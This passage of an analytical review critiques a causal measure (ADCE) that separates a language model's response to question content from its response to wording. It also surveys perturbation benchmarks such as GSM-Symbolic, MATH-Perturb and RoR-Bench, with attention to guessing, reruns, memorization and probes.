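The difference in ADCE between open and closed models probably reflects their accuracy rather than whether their weights are public. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the most capable models of 2024, whereas Llama-2-7b was a small model from the year before. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy accounts for 97.7% of the variation in ADCE, leaving 2.3% for everything else, including whether a model is open or closed. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of their models, so nobody can compare an open and a closed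 model of the same size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had an advantage on the two rewritten tasks because it had checked its own edits.

The comparison by size is more convincing, at least within Llama 2, where the three models share a design and differ mainly in their number of parameters. But the larger models are also more accurate, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of accuracy.

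### Training a model on entailment

Llama-3-8b was an exception to the general pattern, with a slightly negative ADCE on Analytic Entailment. Han and colleagues suspected that the model either lacked the relevant knowledge or had it but did not use it. They thought the second more likely because its training data was so varied.

They tested this by fine-tuning the model, that is, by training it further on examples of the task. They also tried three variants. In the first, each training example came with an instruction that explained entailment: the truth of the first sentence guarantees the truth of the second. The second variant added two solved examples to this instruction. The third put the instruction and the solved examples in the prompt without any training. The Han and colleagues results for Llama-3-8b were as follows:

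| Version | Accuracy | ADCE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.457 | −0.071 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.743 | 0.318 |
| Fine-tuning with instruction | 0.800 | 0.478 |
| Fine-tuning with instruction and solved examples | 0.786 | 0.533 |
| Instruction and solved examples in the prompt only | 0.771 | 0.455 |

The last row is the best evidence for unused knowledge. The model's ADCE rose from negative to higher than ordinary fine-tuning produced, without any change to its weights. A simpler possible explanation is that the model didn't understand what the question asked or how to respond, since its original accuracy of 0.457 was below the 0.5 expected from guessing. In that case, its negative ADCE reflected the prompt as much as any lack of understanding of sentences.

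The training data could have raised ADCE more directly. Han and colleagues divided the 70 source questions into 42 for training and 28 for testing, and kept each question's four edited versions in the same set as the original, which gave 210 training examples and 140 test examples. The training set included content edits with a changed label and surface edits with the original label, and answers that follow this pattern raise ADCE. The test questions were new, but Claude had edited them in the same way, so part of the gain may come from the model learning how Claude edits entailment questions.

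The sample is also very small. If the original model's accuracy on the 28 unedited test questions was close to 0.457, it answered about 13 of them correctly. With two pairs of edits for each of those, ADCE is calculated from about 26 pairs. A value of −0.071 then means that surface edits changed about two more answers than content edits did, so one or two different answers could have made ADCE zero.

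The rise to between 0.318 and 0.533 is too large to dismiss in this way, but the ranking of the four methods is uncertain. Fine-tuning with an instruction beats the prompt-only version by just 0.023, or about one answer in 45, which is weak support for Han and colleagues' conclusion that combining training with a better prompt works better than either alone.

### A planted shortcut

In these experiments, nobody knew in advance how much the models relied on content. Han and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which they introduced a shortcut themselves. They used CivilComments, a collection of online comments rated for toxicity, some of which mention an identity such as a religion or ethnic group. If toxicity and identity terms usually occur together, a model can score well by learning to label any comment that mentions an identity as toxic.

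The researchers sorted comments into two groups according to whether a model could use mentions of an identity as a shortcut for detecting toxicity. The shortcut works in the majority group, where comments that mention an identity are toxic. It fails in the minority group, where such comments are harmless and the toxic comments mention no identity. The researchers built four training sets of 4,526 comments each, with the majority group making up 50%, 70%, 90% or 100% of the set. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8b and Llama-3-70b on these sets, then tested them on 200 new comments from each group. Claude rewrote the test comments to produce the content and surface edits.

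As the majority share rose, accuracy on majority comments stayed high but ADCE fell. On minority comments, accuracy and ADCE moved together. A researcher who checked only accuracy on majority comments would have missed the shortcut.

ADCE can fall when a model labels comments as toxic by looking only for a group's name. Suppose Claude turns an insult aimed at a religious group into a polite remark about the same group. The model still labels the comment toxic, whereas a model that reads the whole comment changes its label to harmless. The unchanged label lowers the total effect. If a surface edit happens to remove the name but keep the insult, the name-only model changes its label, which raises AICE. The lower total effect and the higher AICE both reduce ADCE.

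This is the study's best evidence that ADCE can detect something accuracy misses, because the researchers controlled the strength of the shortcut. ADCE exposed the shortcut using majority comments alone. Accuracy on the minority group can also expose it, but only if someone already knows which shortcut to look for and has collected comments where it fails.

The result still depends on what Claude changed. If a content edit removed both the insult and the group's name, a model using the shortcut would change its label to "harmless", as a careful reader would. ADCE would then be high despite the shortcut. The paper prints no edited comments, so readers can't tell how often this happened.

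The two groups also differ in difficulty. For the majority group, the researchers chose clear cases, with a toxicity rating above 0.8 or below 0.2, but they divided minority comments at 0.5, which includes borderline cases. Lower accuracy on minority comments could therefore come partly from ambiguous labels. An identity term is also part of what a comment means, so it is "surface" here only in the sense that it should not decide the label. The experiment shows that ADCE can detect reliance on an irrelevant feature, which is not quite the same as separating meaning from wording.

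### Later models

Nobody appears to have repeated these measurements on other models, used ADCE in another study or published a detailed criticism of the method. Newer models have since replaced all twelve, so the results describe the models of 2023 and 2024 and may not hold for current ones. Later researchers have tended to design their own tests. *Caliper* (2026), for example, uses a different measure to separate the influence of wording from that of causal structure.

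Based on the lines fitted by Han and colleagues, a model that answers every question correctly should have an ADCE of about 1 on every task except Word Unscrambling, where the predicted value is only 0.73. Han and colleagues have released their code, and others could check this prediction.

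## What the size of each component shows about a model

Han and colleagues interpret ADCE as a measure of a model's comprehension of content and AICE as a measure of its sensitivity to surface form. Both are calculated from how often answers change, and an answer can change or stay the same for several reasons. The table shows four possible patterns, with invented rates for a set of multiplication questions and a set of commonsense questions. ADCE is calculated as TE − AICE.

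| Pattern | Multiplication | Commonsense | Tempting diagnosis | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large content component, small surface component | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | The model works from the content | The new answers are wrong, or the content edits changed more of the wording |
| Both change rates high | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 | 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 | The model relies on wording | Guessing, random sampling, or surface edits that changed the meaning |
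| Both change rates low | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 | 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 | The model repeats an answer whatever the question | Content edits that failed, or a response too weak to change the answer |
| Negative content component | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 | 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15 | The model follows wording instead of content | Chance in a small sample, or surface edits that were harsher than the content edits |

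When both change rates are low, the cause can be memorization. *ReverseMath* (2026) alters math problems so that they ask for a different quantity, and reports that models sometimes still give the original answer. This was more common on older collections such as MATH-500 than on newer ones such as AIME2025, as we would expect if models had seen the older problems in training. But a repeated answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the new question. In one example, altering the problem changed the correct answer from 20 to −1. The model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, then wrote that a number of feet can't be negative and changed its answer to 20.

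Low change rates can also hide a real effect. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-32B short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender from male to female cut the odds of "professor" by about 40%. But the model usually gave one answer a much higher probability than the other, so its answer rarely changed, and the change rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than after a paraphrase.

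Chance alone can produce a negative ADCE, and may have done so for Llama-3-8b on entailment. A model that guesses between two options has a true ADCE of zero, but an estimate from 26 pairs of edits, about as many as in that test, has a standard deviation of about 0.14.

### Guessing looks like reliance on wording

Suppose a model picks at random among k options every time. It repeats its original choice with probability 1/k, even if that choice was correct, so after either kind of edit its answer changes at a rate of

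1 − 1/k

CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so TE and AICE are both 0.8 and ADCE is 0. Entailment has two, so TE and AICE are both 0.5 and ADCE is again 0.

Han and colleagues compare the two components by subtracting AICE from ADCE. The five-option guesser scores −0.8 on this measure, which looks like extreme reliance on wording, although the wording has no influence on its answers. The two-option guesser scores −0.5 and looks less dependent on wording only because it has fewer options.

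A model that guesses one answer more often than the other produces a different pattern. If it answers "entailment" 90% of the time regardless of the question, and the two labels are equally common, its answer changes at a rate of 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18 after either edit. Both rates are low, so a researcher who looked only at AICE might call the model robust.

Most models guess only some of the time. Suppose a model can work out 50 of 100 two-option questions and guesses the rest, getting 25 of those right by luck. For the 50 questions it can work out, every content edit changes its answer and no surface edit does. For the 25 lucky ones, either edit changes half of the answers. The results for the 75 correct answers are then:

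- TE = (50 + 12.5) / 75 = 0.83
- AICE = 12.5 / 75 = 0.17
- ADCE = 50 / 75 = 0.67

Surface edits seem to change one in six of this model's answers, even though wording never influences it. ADCE here is the share of correct answers that did not come from luck, which rises with accuracy. The link between ADCE and accuracy among the twelve models could therefore be partly due to weaker models guessing more. For entailment, the fitted line gives an ADCE of 0.62 at 75% accuracy, close to the 0.67 that guessing alone would produce. The gap is wider at 50% accuracy, where the line gives 0.21 and guessing alone would produce 0.

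### Reruns and paraphrases as baselines

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same four-option questions ten times each to measure how often answers vary when the question is not edited. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge. The table shows the share of questions to which each model gave the same answer in at least nine of the ten runs. A higher temperature makes the choice of words more random.

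| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8b, trained on instructions | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Mixtral-8x7b, trained on instructions | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Accuracy can change little despite this instability. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, the accuracy of the instruction-trained Llama-3-8b fell only from 64.5% to 61.6%, while the share of consistent answers fell from 79% to 50%. The larger models were much more stable. If Han and colleagues sampled answers at random, this stability could partly explain the lower surface sensitivity of their larger models.

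Answers can still vary at temperature zero. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), models judged other models' responses. When the temperature was lowered from 1 to 0, the rate at which repeated verdicts differed fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Whole responses vary more than verdicts. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the average share of distinct texts among GPT-4o-mini's responses at temperature zero was 0.24 when the prompt was repeated exactly and 0.57 when it was altered. Many of these differences would not affect a final answer.

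The rerun that Mahale recommends can serve as a baseline for both change rates. Suppose that, without chance variation, content edits would change 90% of a model's answers and surface edits 10%, and that 20% of its answers change on a rerun. If chance affects all questions equally and never restores an answer that an edit has changed, the measured rates are

TE = 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.92

AICE = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28

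ADCE is now 0.64 instead of 0.80. Subtracting the baseline of 0.20 from each rate gives 0.72 and 0.08, the changes beyond those expected by chance. Dividing these by 0.80, the share of answers that are stable, recovers the original 0.90 and 0.10. Subtraction alone corrects most of the error in AICE but leaves ADCE at 0.64, because ADCE is the difference between the two rates and the baseline cancels.

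The rerun should use the same questions as the edits, because the rerun rate for questions that the model first answered correctly may differ from the rate for the whole test.

A rerun can't show whether an answer changed because the content changed or merely because the text was edited. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1% of the answers. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% alone is not evidence of gender bias.

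They then tested two Llama 3.1 models on 100 patient descriptions, using four kinds of edit and three questions about treatment. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed an effect larger than reruns of the unchanged text would produce. Only two of those 14 also exceeded the effect of a paraphrase. The two comparisons used different statistical tests, so the choice of baseline does not explain the entire drop.

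The size of the paraphrase also affects how many answers change. When asked whether patients could look after themselves at home, the 8-billion-parameter model changed 6% of its answers after paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% after paraphrases that altered 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore match each paraphrase to the other edit by the number of tokens changed.

Strong effects of content still show up against this stricter baseline. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", one model changed 87% of its answers and the other 96%, far more than after matched paraphrases.

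### When the content component has no information of its own

Han and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8b on multiplication questions with spelling errors. They replaced, inserted or deleted one character in each word with a probability that ranged from 0 to 0.9. The last column shows the total effect, which is the sum of the two components.

| Noise level | Accuracy | ADCE | AICE | TE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
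| 0 | 0.710 | 0.733 | 0.264 | 0.997 |
| 0.2 | 0.497 | 0.681 | 0.319 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.550 | 0.448 | 0.998 |
| 0.7 | 0.093 | 0.438 | 0.556 | 0.994 |
| 0.9 | 0.031 | 0.444 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

The total effect is about 1, its maximum, in every row because masking a number almost always changed the answer. ADCE was therefore about 1 − AICE, so the fall in ADCE and the rise in AICE are the same result. Han and colleagues suggest that noise damages the information about content and so makes the model depend more on surface, but this result doesn't show whether the influence of content itself fell. Testing that would require a content edit that sometimes leaves the answer unchanged, or one that tests whether the model can find a new product.

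AICE may also have risen because misspelled questions leave the model less certain of its answers, so more of them would change on a rerun. The results at the highest noise level offer little evidence either way. If the test used all 1,000 questions, the model answered only about 31 correctly at that level, which gives 62 pairs of edits and a margin of error of at least 12 percentage points.

A total effect near 1 is also hard to reconcile with the study's small initial trial. There, the same model apparently repeated 53% of its answers after a content edit, which would make the total effect 0.47.

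In a second experiment, Han and colleagues left the questions unchanged and replaced some correct answers in the answer key with wrong ones. They conclude that this "label noise" affects ADCE and AICE less than accuracy and doesn't change them significantly. The claim is plausible because a wrong key affects only which questions pass the first step, not how the model responds to edits. However, in both the preprint and the published version, all 15 results in the table for this experiment are identical to those in the table for spelling errors. The printed figures also contradict the conclusion, since ADCE falls from 0.733 to 0.444. One table was probably printed twice by mistake, and the claim has no support without the missing results.

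### Sufficiency and necessity

Han and colleagues argue that ADCE is more informative than accuracy because it combines two probabilities from Pearl's work on causation. The probability of necessity applies to cases where a cause and its effect both occurred, and is the chance that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. The probability of sufficiency applies to cases where neither occurred, and is the chance that the cause would have produced the effect. They prove that

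ADCE = (TE / 2) × sufficiency + ((1 − AICE) / 2) × necessity

The proof assumes monotonicity, which here means that if a surface edit changes the answer to a question, the content edit changes it too. Suppose that content edits change 90 of 100 answers and surface edits change 20. Under monotonicity, the questions fall into these groups:

| | Surface edit changes the answer | Surface edit does not |
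|---|---|---|
| Content edit changes the answer | 20 | 70 |
| Content edit does not | 0 | 10 |

ADCE is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which is the share of questions in the upper right cell. In the proof, sufficiency equals ADCE / TE, or 70/90 = 0.778. Necessity equals ADCE / (1 − AICE), or 70/80 = 0.875. The formula then gives

0.45 × 0.778 + 0.40 × 0.875 = 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7

The two terms are always equal. Each probability is ADCE divided by some quantity, and its weight is half that quantity, so each term is half of ADCE. The theorem is correct but adds no information beyond TE and AICE.

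ADCE also does not show which of the two probabilities is low. A second model with a TE of 0.7 and an AICE of 0 also has an ADCE of 0.7, but its sufficiency is 1 and its necessity is 0.7. Readers can distinguish it from the first model only if TE and AICE are reported separately.

The names "necessity" and "sufficiency" are also reversed between the main text and the proof. The main text implies that the content edit is the cause and a changed answer is the effect. Sufficiency is then 0.875, meaning that a content edit would change 87.5% of the answers that a surface edit leaves unchanged, and necessity is 0.778. With these values, the formula gives 0.705 instead of 0.7. It is exact only with the proof's definitions, where the surface edit is the cause and an unchanged answer is the effect.

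Researchers can count the exceptions to monotonicity instead of assuming there are none, because every question receives both edits. Suppose 10 answers change only after the surface edit, 10 change after each edit and 80 change only after the content edit. TE, AICE and ADCE are the same as before, but the two shares rise from 0.778 to 80/90 = 0.889 and from 0.875 to 80/80 = 1. ADCE can't be negative under monotonicity, so the theorem can't apply to a sample where it is, such as the one for Llama-3-8b on entailment.

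### Different questions and wrong answers

Testing each model only on the questions it answered correctly can make a weaker model look more robust than a stronger one. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and that surface edits change 5% of correct answers to easy questions and 40% of correct answers to hard ones, for any model. A model that answers everything correctly has an AICE of 22.5%, while a model that answers only the easy questions correctly has an AICE of 5%. The scores differ only because the weaker model is not retested on the hard questions.

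Researchers can remove this difference by comparing models on the questions that all of them answered correctly. That subset will contain mostly easy questions, so they also need to report each model's accuracy on the full set.

ADCE also does not depend on whether a new answer is correct. Two models can have the same ADCE even if one gives the correct new product for 85% of the edited questions and the other for 15%.

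*MatheMagic* (2025) tests models on arithmetic with an altered rule and separates wrong answers that would be correct in ordinary arithmetic from those that match neither the ordinary nor the altered rule. A study of edited questions can likewise separate the old answer from other wrong answers.

The same study also removes questions where the two rules give the same result, which made up 19.8% of the total. Without worked examples, Qwen2.5 72B scored 19.8% on the full set and 0.0% after their removal. An edited question can have the same flaw, as when "50 times 20" becomes "40 times 25" and the answer is still 1000.

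### Content that does not reach the answer

A small content component shows that a model's answers did not follow the content, but the model may still have represented the content internally. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 80 yes-or-no questions whose text contradicts common sense, such as one describing a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The correct answer to each question depends only on its text.

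For each question, the researchers recorded the model's hidden state, the numbers that the network has computed by the last token of the question. They then predicted the correct answer from those numbers using a linear probe, a simple classifier that they had trained only on questions where the text and common sense agree. Across eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe was right at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own answers were right only 35.0% to 52.5% of the time.

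Measuring how often the answer changes would make these models look insensitive to content. If an edit replaces "smoking causes lung cancer" with "smoking prevents lung cancer" and a model keeps giving the common-sense answer, both TE and ADCE are low, even though the hidden state has changed with the text.

The answer format also made a large difference. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 26.3% when asked for a yes or no. It scored 98.8% when it had to choose between two options, labelled A and B, that showed the cause and effect in opposite orders. A model's content component could therefore be small in one format and large in another.

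A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. Ding and Zhang tested the 7-billion-parameter model on 30 pairs of ordinary questions with cause and effect reversed. Removing the relevant direction from the hidden state nearly eliminated the difference between the model's outputs for the two questions in a pair, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But pushing the hidden state along the same direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. The direction seems to play some part in the model's processing but does not control the answer by itself.

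The probe may also depend partly on wording. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label it learned was partly confounded with the question's format. Probes trained on one phrasing averaged only 67.2% on others. This weakens the evidence that the probe responds only to content, although the gap between probe and answer appeared with all five phrasings they tried.

Arithmetic gives a similar result. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on sums such as 327 + 471. They chose equal numbers of sums that the model got right and wrong, and trained probes to predict the first digit of the correct result. Several kinds of probe were right more than 90% of the time, so they must often have predicted the correct digit when the model's answer was wrong.

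The two numbers were already easy to read from the hidden state in an early layer, but the probes could reliably find the correct result only in later layers. This is evidence that the probes did not simply read the numbers and learn to add them. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model probably holds partial, noisy information about the result, which the probes refine, rather than a clean copy of the correct answer.

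### What a careful diagnosis would report

A single ADCE value isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but researchers who already edit questions and rerun models can collect most of the missing evidence with modest extra effort.

| Measurement | Rival explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| TE and AICE separately, with the number of questions and a margin of error | A total effect at its ceiling, or a result that depends on a few answers |
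| The number of questions whose answers change after both edits, only one or neither | Failures of monotonicity that cancel within ADCE |
| The change rate on reruns of the unedited questions, with the same settings | Guessing and random sampling |
| The change rate after paraphrases that alter as many words as the content edit, with people checking the meaning | Sensitivity to any edit, or edits that did not do what they were meant to |
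| The shares of content-edited questions that receive the correct new answer, the old answer or another answer | Wrong answers that count as responses to content |
| The probability of each answer, where the model provides it | Effects too small to change the answer |
| Results on questions that all the models answered correctly, and accuracy on the full set | Differences in the difficulty of the questions |
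| Results for the same questions in a second answer format | Content that the model represents but does not express |

The commonsense model in the second pattern changes its answers 80% of the time after either edit. The most useful first step is to rerun the unedited questions. If 80% of the answers still change, the result matches random guessing among five options, and there is no evidence that wording matters. If only 5% change, the edits caused most of the changes, and the next step is to check whether the surface edits kept the original meaning.

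## Newer tests that change wording and content separately

Few researchers besides Han and colleagues have measured both a content and a surface component, but many have built tests relevant to one of them. Some tests keep the correct answer and change names, sentence order, tone or irrelevant details, so they measure surface effects. Others change a few words to alter the task, which shows whether a model responds to the content at all. Researchers report the results of nearly all these tests as a fall in accuracy.

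On questions that a model first answered correctly, the fall in accuracy after a surface edit is simply AICE. After a content edit, the fall has two parts:

fall in accuracy = share of old answers + share of new but wrong answers

TE is one minus the share of edited questions on which the model repeats its old answer. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 edited questions right, repeats its old answer to 25 and gives a different wrong answer to 35. Accuracy falls by 60 points and TE is 75%, but only the 25 repeated answers suggest that the model missed the change.

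### GSM-Symbolic and the causes of a drop

Mirzadeh and colleagues released GSM-Symbolic in 2024. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates and made 50 new versions of each by varying the names and numbers. The 25 models they tested did consistently worse on the new versions, which they took as a sign of limited logical reasoning. In another variant, they added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. Golsefid (2026) recounts in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* that this reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

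The variant with the irrelevant clause estimates the surface component, because the correct answer stays the same. The main version changes both the names, which are part of the surface, and the numbers, which are part of the content, so it does not isolate either component.

Other causes can also lower the score. Suppose a model answered 100 problems correctly. An experimenter then changes the names, uses larger numbers and adds a distracting sentence, and the model gets only 78 right. Making the changes one at a time would show where the 22 points went. These figures are invented:

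| Version | Correct answers | Fall from previous row | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems, first run | 100 | | |
| Original problems, second run | 95 | 5 | random sampling |
| New names | 94 | 1 | wording |
| New names and larger numbers | 86 | 8 | harder arithmetic |
| The same, plus a neutral sentence | 83 | 3 | longer text |
| The same, with a distracting sentence instead | 78 | 5 | distraction |

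New names and distraction account for only 6 points of the 22-point drop. Larger numbers account for the most, 8 points, but a model could lose those by miscalculating even if it understood every problem. Making the changes in a different order could also give different figures, because the changes may interact.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic are larger on the whole than those in the original questions. They retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows some templates to be harder than others. Only 8 showed a significant change in accuracy. When the researchers also took the size of the numbers into account, the change was no longer significant for 4 of those 8. For 5 of the 8, the change disappeared under all four alternative prompts, two of which asked the model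 to write a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself.

This shows that much of the original evidence was too weak to support a general claim about reasoning. The other 12 models may still have been affected, because with only 100 original questions, the comparison could miss a real drop of a few points.

### Edits that should not change the answer

Golsefid used the same 100 problems to test o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, along with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and the small open model Phi-4-mini. Six kinds of edit, including paraphrases, typos, new formatting and irrelevant sentences, left the correct answer unchanged. Each kind had up to five levels of severity, and a model was counted as having "collapsed" at the first level where its accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the unedited problems.

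The stronger models performed well despite paraphrases, typing errors and formatting changes. Irrelevant or padded text made GPT-4o-mini's performance collapse, but not Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The performance of all four models collapsed when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, such as a hint to use the wrong operation. It is hard to call this failure surface sensitivity, because an instruction is part of the task.

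A seventh kind of edit made the problem unanswerable, so it tested how the models responded to content. The models reliably noticed when essential information was missing, as in Han and colleagues' questions with a masked number. But when a problem rested on an impossible premise, they usually calculated an answer anyway.

Surface effects seem to grow with difficulty. *FormInv* (2026) tested nine models on reworded mathematical theorems. On a hard set, where accuracy ranged from 38% to 81%, every model scored at least 17% on the paper's measure of inconsistency between wordings. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, were the most consistent. Some of this inconsistency may come from guessing.

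To exclude rewordings that changed the meaning, *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a test of medical triage advice, compares models only on cases where clinicians' majority verdict was the same before and after rewording. Even in these cases, rewriting the text in an uncertain tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on one triage question from 96.0% to 86.6%. The filter is useful but can miss changes in meaning, because a case can become more doubtful while the majority verdict stays the same.

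### Small edits that change the task

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, made two edited versions of 279 difficult competition problems. Both versions have a new correct answer, so both test the response to content. The simple edit, usually a change of numbers, leaves the method of solution the same. The hard edit changes about as little text, but the old method no longer works. These are the results for 4 of the 18 models:

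| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The simple edit is a useful control for memorization. The two reasoning models at the top of the table lost almost no accuracy on it, so they were not just repeating memorized answers. MetaMath-13B, an older model, apparently did repeat some. It solved 32% of the original problems from the collection's training set but only 5% of those from the test set. After simple edits, it solved 7% and 8%, respectively.

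The hard edits were meant to require more advanced mathematics, so o1-mini's drop of 16.5 points between the simple and hard edits does not measure insensitivity to content alone. From reading 20 errors, Huang and colleagues estimate that o1-mini carried over a memorized method or assumption in 40% of its errors. At that rate, memorization would explain failures on fewer than 9% of the hard problems.

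One of their examples starts with ten people at a round table, three of whom are chosen at random to give presentations. The original problem asks for the probability that the three sit next to each other, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the second presenter must also sit between the first and third, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1/12. In 20 repeated trials, however, the model was right half the time, and only 30% of its mistakes were of this kind, so the single printed response makes the error look more consistent than it was.

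The drops are much larger for familiar puzzles. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoR-Bench, which includes 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, mostly at elementary school level. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other, and the question is when they will meet. In the edited version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. OpenAI's o1 scored 86.1% on the original problems and 29.9% on the edited ones, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7%. Long reasoning did not help much, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.1% on the edited problems with it and 26.8% without it.

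A model might treat the edited condition as a typo and answer a corrected version of the question. Yan and colleagues tested this by adding a statement that the problems were correct and should be taken literally. This raised o1's score on the edited problems from 29.9% to 41.0%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 22.7% to 26.3%. Treating the edit as a typo therefore explains part of o1's drop in score and little of DeepSeek-R1's.

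Another possible explanation is that 32 of the edited problems have no solution, which o1 recognized only 13.75% of the time. But even without those problems, its score would be just 34%. The researchers also chose originals that leading models answered well, which raised the starting score. Because they scored only whether an answer was right, the size of the drop doesn't show how often a model gave the old answer. *ReverseMath* counts old answers separately, which makes its results easier to relate to TE.

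### Altered riddles and everyday questions

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the only explanation needed is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

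Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each version ten times. They averaged 84.9% accuracy on the riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions. The 100 people who took the test averaged 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the altered versions. Because the altered versions were easier for people, greater difficulty is unlikely to have caused the models' drop.

Memorization is a better explanation. To measure it, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

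The models responded somewhat to the edit, looking for a trick in 82.7% of their answers to the riddles and 49.7% of their answers to the altered versions. All nine models ran with reasoning turned off, so they may do better in normal use.

Another test began with a question that spread online in February 2026, which asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. Several leading models recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, gave a similar question to six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the log probability of "walk" minus that of "drive", then hid, neutralized or reversed one part of the question at a time. Changing the distance moved this score 8.7 to 38 times as much as changing the goal.

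This is closer to a causal decomposition than most accuracy tests are, because it measures the effects of two parts of the same question on one scale. But distance, like the identity terms in Han and colleagues' toxicity experiment, is part of the content rather than the wording, and it should affect the answer when the trip is to a coffee shop.

Li and colleagues then wrote 500 questions of this type and tested 14 models, ten times per question. They counted a question as correct only if all ten answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 74.6%, though 86.0% of its individual answers were right. Much of its shortfall from a perfect score therefore came from questions it got right on some runs and wrong on others.

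Some questions are paired with a version that lacks the hidden condition. For example, walking is fine if the goal is to pick up a gift card at the car wash. Twelve of the 14 models did worse on these versions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.7% on questions with the condition and 46.8% on those without it. Some of its correct answers on questions with the condition may have come from a general preference for the more cautious option, so a test with only trick questions would have overstated how much the model responds to content.

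### Humanity's First Exam

The most recent evidence comes from Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, who gave 544 questions to 18 models. The questions are easy for most people, and 58% of them include an image. They form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that may have new names, reordered clauses or a different visual layout. The models answered each question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would be right on one try, on four tries at the same question, and on four tries at all four questions in a family. The five best models scored as follows:

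| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Four tries at all four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

The last column averages 86%, about 11 points below the first. Each family gives a model four questions it could fail, so this gap is not a surface effect. A model that always gives the same answers and fails 2.5% of the questions, each in a different family, fails 10% of the families. It scores 90% even if the variants are no harder for it than the originals. GPT-6.2 Astra's results look much like this. Its score hardly changes when it has to answer the same question correctly four times, so most of its failures come from a few questions that it consistently gets wrong.

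Comparing originals with variants is more informative. Across the top 12 models, the rate of being right on all four tries differs by at most 4.5 points between originals and variants. But an average can hide effects that cancel out. When one of these models fails in a family, it usually fails on only one of the four questions and solves the other three every time. The cause could be sensitivity to wording, or it could be difficulty, because the variants can have different pictures and different correct answers. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, so that variant was probably harder.

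The scores also understate how well the models handle ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed.

### Which tests separate the causes

The controls in these tests differ:

| Test | Repeated runs | Control for difficulty | Evidence on the cause of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, retested by Długosz and colleagues | 50 versions per problem instead | size of the numbers | four other prompt formats |
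| MATH-Perturb, by Huang and colleagues | one run in the main results | a simple edit of the same problem | a reading of 20 errors |
| RoR-Bench, by Yan and colleagues | five | mostly elementary problems | a prompt that rules out typing errors |
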